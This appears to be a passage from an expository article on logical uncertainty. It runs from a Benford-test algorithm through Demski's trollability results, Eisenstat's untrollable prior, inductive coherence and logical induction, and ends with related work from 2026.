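The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Its running time is on the order of T(N)·N⁴·log T(N). With T(N) = N², an answer for the thousandth sentence could take more than 10^19 steps, or over 400 years at a billion steps per second, and the algorithm would consider only programs of fewer than ten bits. There is also little direct evidence about the Benford sequence, because only two of its terms, 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, have known first digits, and neither begins with 1. A program for a wider reference class,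 such as sentences about the first digits of powers of 3, could supply many more settled cases, but the theorem gives no bound on how large N must be before the answers are good.

The algorithm's answers are consistent with one another along irreducible patterns. For example, if the sentences for each of the nine possible first digits form such a pattern with the frequency given by Benford's law, the nine answers converge to numbers that add up to 1, because log10(2/1) + log10(3/2) + ... + log10(10/9) = log10 10. Outside irreducible patterns, this consistency is not guaranteed. The published paper calls this the algorithm's main drawback, since the algorithm is not designed to satisfy the probability axioms in the limit, as Demski's and Christiano's methods are. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* presents learning from statistical patterns and respecting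 logical relations as separate tasks.

Garrabrant and colleagues could not tell whether the algorithm's answers for an independent sentence ψ converge as pairs of negation signs are added to ψ. In 2015 they left open whether any program could both pass the generalised test and converge in this way on every sentence, and whether the limits could form a coherent assignment.

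## Updating on proofs one at a time, and logical induction (2015–2026)

A reasoner can condition on each new proof as it arrives. Its starting prior then only has to obey propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", because the reasoner learns the rest of mathematics from the proofs. The prior does not have to be coherent over PA, which no program can achieve. Steiner's robot works this way, starting with equal weights on truth-table rows, and conditioning on true theorems sometimes moves its probabilities in the wrong direction. Every computable prior of this kind has the same problem, whether or not it is uniform.

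### What one implication does to a belief

Suppose the reasoner learns "A implies B". This is false only if A is true and B is false, so conditioning removes the weight w = P(A∧¬B) and rescales the rest:

P(A | A implies B) = (P(A) − w)/(1 − w).

The result is below P(A) whenever w is positive and P(A) is less than 1, because P(A) − w is then less than P(A)·(1 − w).

The toy language with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gives A a probability of 0.7. Learning "A implies B" deletes the row with weight 0.3, in which A is true and B is false. The probability of A falls to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and the probability of B rises from 0.6 to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. All the cases in which A is false survive, so the odds on A are multiplied by P(B|A). Here P(B|A) is 4/7, so the odds fall from 7:3 to 4:3.

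Sometimes a drop like this is reasonable. The axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory, implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this unbelievable has a reason to doubt the axiom. But the probability of A also falls if B is a theorem the reasoner has not proved yet. In that case the implication is no evidence about A, because any proof of B is easily turned into a proof of "A implies B", whatever A is.

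If the reasoner then learns B, the probability of A becomes 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, just as if it had learned B first. The damage to A's probability is therefore temporary, unless someone keeps supplying new implications.

### An adversary who tells only the truth

Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) shows that someone who chooses the order of the theorems can push a belief up and down at will without ever saying anything false. The simplest version, which the post credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, assumes three things about the prior P:

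- a program can compute it;
- it is coherent in propositional logic;
- it gives no theorem of PA probability 0.

Let x be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The key step is to show that some theorem t has P(t|x) ≤ 1/2. Suppose there were none. Then P(s|x) would be above 1/2 for every theorem s and below 1/2 for every refutable sentence s, since the negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem. A program could compute P(s|x) for any sentence s and answer "yes" if it was above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. (Assume for simplicity that the program computes exact fractions.) It would then answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence.

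No program that always halts with an answer can answer "yes" to every theorem of PA and "no" to every sentence PA refutes, even if it may answer either way on independent sentences. Let σ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "the program answers 'no' to σ". If the program answers "no", its run can be turned into a PA proof that it does, so σ is a theorem and the answer should have been "yes". If the program answers "yes", PA likewise proves that it does not answer "no", so PA refutes σ and the answer should have been "no".

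The adversary searches the theorems until it finds a theorem t with P(t|x) ≤ 1/2, then shows the reasoner a proof of "x implies t". This at least halves the odds on x. The updated prior still meets all three assumptions, so the adversary can repeat this. If P(x) starts at 1/2, ten rounds bring it down to 1/1025 or less. Theorems of the form "not x implies t" push P(x) back up, because they halve the odds on ¬x. If x is independent of PA and P gives positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute, P(x) never reaches 0 or 1, so the adversary can keep reversing direction forever.

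Demski's follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016), points out that a weaker adversary is enough, because each theorem need not halve the odds. If each theorem multiplies the odds by 0.99, 688 theorems cut them by a factor of 1,000.

A commenter on the original post asked whether it would be enough for the theorem prover to always follow "x implies t" with "not x implies t". Together they are equivalent to t, so the reasoner ends up with P(x|t), and the second update may largely cancel the first one's shift in the probability of x. But this doesn't protect against an adversary, who can choose a t that itself has the form "x implies u".

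Demski worries more about reasoners misleading themselves by the order in which they search for proofs than about outside adversaries. A sentence that PA decides gets the right probability once the reasoner finds its proof or refutation, but until then its probability can be arbitrarily far from the truth.

### Updating on provability

Perhaps a reasoner who sees a proof of t should condition on the fact that t is provable, rather than on t itself. The main theorem of *All Mathematicians are Trollable* covers this case. Here □t stands for the arithmetical sentence "PA proves t", and ◊x for "PA does not refute x". Demski requires P to be coherent with a logic of provability called GLS, in which whatever is provable is true. A program can decide which inferences are valid in GLS, so this requirement does not make P uncomputable.

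If PA refutes x, it also proves "x implies y" for every y. Learning □(x implies y) therefore removes none of the cases in which PA refutes x, and it multiplies the odds on ◊x by the probability of □(x implies y) given ◊x. For some theorem y this factor is at most 1/2. If PA does not refute x, it cannot prove both "x implies y" and "x implies not y". So if the factor were above 1/2 for every theorem, it would be below 1/2 for every refutable sentence, and a program could again tell the two apart. (The post argues through a lemma in which one inequality points the wrong way, but the theorem does not need that step.)

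The reasoner believes that whatever PA refutes is false, so P(x) cannot exceed P(◊x), and the adversary can lower P(x) by pushing P(◊x) towards 0. To raise P(x), the adversary pushes P(◊¬x) towards 0, which lowers P(¬x). The adversary can insert extra theorems into any sequence the reasoner would otherwise have seen so that the probabilities of some sentences never converge.

Demski had proposed updating on provability so that a reasoner would respond to a proof in a way its earlier self would have endorsed. A month after the follow-up, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016), Demski called coherence with GLS a highly questionable model of bounded rationality. A remark made at MIRI suggested instead that the reasoner goes wrong by ignoring how the evidence was selected. For example, someone shown ten red balls from a ball pit should conclude much less about the pit if they know the balls were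 picked for being red.

### Sentences as a sequence of revelations

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) presents a prior by Sam Eisenstat that includes a model of how theorems reach the reasoner. Eisenstat's prior is the Demski prior with a weaker consistency check. It still draws sentences from a distribution μ, but discards only those that contradict the earlier ones in propositional logic. The check treats each quantified statement as a single unit, so it can be done with a truth table, which may take exponential time but always finishes.

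Eisenstat read the sequence as the order in which sentences are revealed. If t is the nth theorem to be proved, the reasoner conditions on "the nth sentence in the sequence is t", which is stronger than "t is true". The probability of x is then the chance that x enters the sequence if the random draws continue from the theorems proved so far.

A program can compute this probability to within any margin of error, because it can carry out every consistency check and work out how many draws will almost certainly settle x. This does not conflict with the theorem that no program computes a coherent assignment over PA, because at every finite stage the prior is coherent only in propositional logic.

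The adversary's method no longer works. As long as the revealed theorems leave x open in propositional logic, the next sentence could be x, with probability at least μ(x), or ¬x, with probability at least μ(¬x). So

μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(¬x),

whatever theorems the reasoner has seen and in whatever order.

Suppose a pool contains A, B and their negations, all with equal weight, and the reasoner has just seen a proof of "A implies B". If the next draw is A, then A is true, and if it is ¬A or ¬B, then A is false. If it is B, then A and ¬A are still equally likely. The probability of A is therefore 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, compared with 1/3 if the reasoner counts truth-table rows. The gap widens as A gains more proven consequences. With ten, and all weights still equal, A has a probability of about 0.09 under this process and 1/1025 under row counting. An adversary who keeps proving consequences of A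 will run out of sentences with large weights, because the weights add up to 1.

The bounds are very loose for most sentences. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), a later presentation of the same result, points out that only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given level, such as fewer than 100 above 0.01. If x and ¬x each have weight 2^−50, the guarantee allows nearly every probability between 0 and 1, so an adversary may still push the probability of x from near 0 to near 1.

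The prior also fails to learn from confirmed cases. Its probabilities depend only on what the revealed theorems imply in propositional logic. Let G be Goldbach's conjecture, and suppose the reasoner has seen proofs of a million of its cases, along with proofs that G implies each of them. In propositional logic, the implications add nothing once the cases are known, and the cases are unconnected with G. If swapping G and ¬G throughout every sentence leaves the weights unchanged, G has probability 1/2 both before and after the reasoner sees these proofs. Carnap rejected equal weights on state descriptions for much the same reason.

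### Why the beliefs settle

The reasoner's probabilities converge even for sentences that are never proved or refuted. A comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician* gives a careful version of the argument. If a sentence ψ has weight 0.001, there is a finite set Φ of sentences, including ψ, whose combined weight is more than 0.99999. In repeated draws from μ, the chance that a sentence outside Φ is drawn before ψ is less than 0.00001/0.00101, or about 1%. So with about 99% probability, only sentences in Φ affect whether ψ enters the sequence.

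Since Φ is finite, there are only finitely many ways to assign truth values to its members. Each new theorem may rule out some of these assignments, but eventually no more will be ruled out. Theorems revealed after that can change the probability of ψ only through sentences outside Φ, so they change it by at most about one percentage point. A large enough Φ makes this change as small as one likes.

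The limit depends only on which theorems are eventually revealed, not on their order. If every theorem of PA eventually appears, the limit is coherent over PA. No program can compute that limit, so none can work out in general how long the reasoner must wait before the probabilities are close to it. The last pattern to be ruled out may depend on an extremely long proof.

### Programs as constraints

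Appel's *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (February 2018) tries to add learning to Eisenstat's prior. In Eisenstat's version, propositional consistency is the only constraint on which sentences can come next. Appel replaces that constraint with a growing pool of randomly drawn programs, each of which reads a list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a time limit. For example, a program might reject any list that contradicts the output of some other program, in effect trusting that output.

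1. Draw a program, and add it to the pool if it accepts the sentences revealed so far.
2. Draw a sentence φ, and ask each program in the pool whether φ or ¬φ could come next.
3. Remove the programs that run out of time or reject both.
4. Compare the total weight of the programs that allow only φ with that of the programs that allow only ¬φ. Choose φ or ¬φ at random in proportion to these weights, and remove the programs that allowed only the other one.

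If the reasoner conditions on true theorems, programs that disagree with them drop out while constraints that always hold keep their weight, so the reasoner would come to rely on the constraints that have survived. Because every round settles the sentence it draws, Appel expects that a program can compute the probabilities to within a known error, as it can for Eisenstat's prior.

Appel presents these properties as likely, without proving them, and invites readers to look for flaws. Appel then found one: a constraint may accept every sentence so far and still reach a point where it rejects both φ and ¬φ. It then leaves the pool, so the reasoner becomes nearly certain that a rule which has always held will eventually fail. Conditioning the probabilities of φ and ¬φ on either one appearing might fix this, but Appel did not work out the details. The prior is also awkward for predicting sequences,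 because it assumes that either φ or ¬φ will appear within a predictable time, and a theorem prover may produce neither for a very long time.

### Inductive coherence

A different approach puts conditions directly on a program's successive estimates and does not ask how it updates them. Let M_n(φ) be the estimate for φ at stage n. A sequence of sentences is quickly computable if a program can write down its nth member in time polynomial in n. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues require that

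- the estimate for a contradiction tend to 0;
- M_n(φn) converge for every quickly computable sequence in which each sentence provably implies the next;
- M_n(φn) + M_n(ψn) + M_n(χn) tend to 1 for any three quickly computable sequences such that, for each n, PA proves that exactly one of φn, ψn and χn is true.

Most of the definition's strength comes from the last condition. For a quickly computable sequence of theorems, using contradictions for the other two sequences shows that the estimates for the theorems tend to 1. If φn and ψn are provably equivalent, the condition applies both to φn, ¬φn and a contradiction, and to ψn, ¬φn and a contradiction. Subtracting one result from the other shows that the estimates for φn and ψn approach each other, even if the proofs of equivalence are far too long to find by stage n.

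The conditions also make the limit for each sentence coherent, because one sentence repeated forever counts as a quickly computable sequence. But they do not require the estimates to match frequencies. Garrabrant and colleagues note that an inductively coherent program might not give probability 10% to the 10^100th digit of π being 7. Their separate algorithm for the Benford test handles frequencies, but they did not know how to combine the two.

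### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

*Logical Induction* (2016) derives both kinds of learning from a single condition, a weaker version of the one used in the betting argument for coherence. The condition requires only that no bettor with limited computing power can make unlimited profits from limited risk by betting at the given prices.

On day n, the reasoner announces a price P_n(φ) for a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true. A program adds theorems to a public list. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. A trader is a rule for buying and selling tickets each day, based on the prices so far. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

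A world is plausible on day n if it obeys propositional logic and makes every theorem listed by then true. In each plausible world, a trader's tickets and cash have a definite total value. The trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

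If a ticket on "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, a trader can buy one a day. Once the sentence is on the list, each ticket is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever after a limited initial risk. Traders can also profit from sentences that are never settled. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader can buy ten tickets on φ at 20 cents each and ten on ψ at 30 cents each for $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, the tickets are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

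Traders must adjust their orders continuously as prices change, because otherwise the market might have no price at which it could settle. Suppose a sentence χ is equivalent to "the price of χ is below 50 cents today", and a trader buys χ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above. The market then can't settle at any price. If the trader instead shifts gradually from buying to selling, it does neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

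The same idea leads to an algorithm. For any trader, a program can find prices at which that trader has nothing to gain. The algorithm goes through a list of all efficiently computable traders, combines more and more of them into one large trader, and each day finds prices that this trader cannot beat. This works for any list of theorems that a program can produce, in any order.

### What follows from the condition

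Each property of a logical inductor is proved by describing a trader who could exploit the prices if the property failed. For example, if a ticket's price kept falling below 30 cents and rising above 70 forever, a trader could buy at the lows and sell at the highs. The trader would make at least 40 cents on every swing and never have more than 30 cents at risk, so the profits would be unlimited, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out. An adversary who chooses the order of the proofs therefore cannot keep a price moving between two fixed levels forever. Demski's theorem does not apply, because a logical inductor does not have to set each day's prices by conditioning the previous day's prices on the latest theorem.

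The limiting prices are coherent over PA. If the limits for two incompatible sentences did not add up to the limit for their disjunction, a trader could buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one every day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes these proofs as standard betting arguments translated into the language of traders.

For any efficiently computable sequence of theorems φ1, φ2, φ3, ..., the price of φn on day n tends to $1, even if the list does not reach the proof of φn until long afterwards. If the prices were too low infinitely often, a trader could buy a ticket, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and start again.

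The same condition makes prices match frequencies. Suppose a proportion p of the sentences in a sequence are true, PA decides every one of them, and no efficient strategy, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a part of the sequence with a different proportion. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p. If the last digits of the 10^n-th primes are unpredictable in this sense, the prices of tickets on 1, 3, 7 and 9 each tend to 25 cents. Inductive coherence requires only that the four prices add up to nearly $1.

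Even a good reasoner can look badly calibrated. *Logical Induction* describes clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, ... sentences, where the parity of a remote digit of π settles every sentence in a cluster at once. Someone who cannot compute the digits should give each sentence a probability of about 50%. But the tenth cluster contains a billion sentences, which is 90% of the total up to that point. If they are all true, at least 90% of the sentences given a probability of 50% have turned out true, and if the next cluster is false, the proportion drops below 10%. The general theorem therefore guarantees that the average probability approaches the frequency of truth only when that frequency converges. Otherwise, it guarantees only that the two come close repeatedly, not that they stay close.

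The probability a logical inductor assigns to an independent sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* explains, this lets the inductor condition on the sentence as a new axiom without dividing by zero. The result is a logical inductor for the enlarged theory.

### The four tests

*Logical Induction* lists 17 properties that people have wanted in such a reasoner and shows that its algorithm has the first 12. The algorithm is not certain of every true Π1 sentence, is not efficient, and has no method for deciding which questions deserve more computation. The paper leaves unclear whether the algorithm has the other two properties, one of which is solving Glymour's problem of old evidence, as Garber had tried to do. The algorithm's results on the four tests for a prior depend heavily on how long one is prepared to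 wait.

| Test | Eventually | On a given day |
|---|---|---|
| coherence | exact in the limit | never exact over PA |
| independence of language | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| computability | the limit is not computable | computable, but impractical |
| response to evidence | learns every efficiently describable pattern | no guarantee |

The condition doesn't restrict prices over any fixed number of days. If a logical inductor's prices for the first million days are all replaced with 50 cents, the market is still a logical inductor. A trader that exploited the altered market could be imitated in the original market by a trader with the altered prices built in, and their profits would differ by only a limited amount, because the prices differ on only a million days. The condition therefore permits the one-half rule for any finite number of days. The paper gives only poor bounds on how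 long good behaviour takes to appear, and describes its algorithm as theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

The logical induction criterion also depends on which traders it allows. Polynomial time is a convenient limit, but a stricter one would give a faster reasoner that recognises fewer patterns. For an independent sentence, the criterion does not determine the limiting probability, so it cannot settle whether "PA is consistent" should have probability 0.6 or 0.9. It only keeps the probability away from 0 and 1, by a margin that depends on the sentence's complexity and therefore on the notation.

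### Work from 2026

The approach is still in use. Levine's survey *Math for AI Safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty. The survey considers programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. Such a program may have to act before it can prove what the other will do, and a logical inductor would give it a probability that the other will cooperate.

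*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), which cites logical induction as a precursor, applies the idea to language models. It trains them to avoid guaranteed betting losses, using limited classes of traders and an adversary that also learns. Limiting the traders makes the test practical, but a model that passes could still be vulnerable to bets that those traders can't find.

Mercier and colleagues, who do not cite *Logical Induction*, wrote in June 2026 that they were still unsure how to define a computable probability function that learns logically. Logical inductors are at least a partial answer, since a program can compute each day's prices, and those prices can approach the right values before proofs are found. But Mercier and colleagues' complaint about long-run guarantees without known rates of convergence also applies to logical inductors.

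Their own suggestion, that a reasoner who has learned A and "A implies B" should be certain of B, is easy to satisfy. The two premises imply B in propositional logic, so every prior that is coherent in propositional logic meets the requirement whenever the premises have positive joint probability. Eisenstat's prior meets it at every stage, but so do all the priors that Demski's adversary can manipulate, so the requirement alone does not protect a reasoner from being misled by true theorems.
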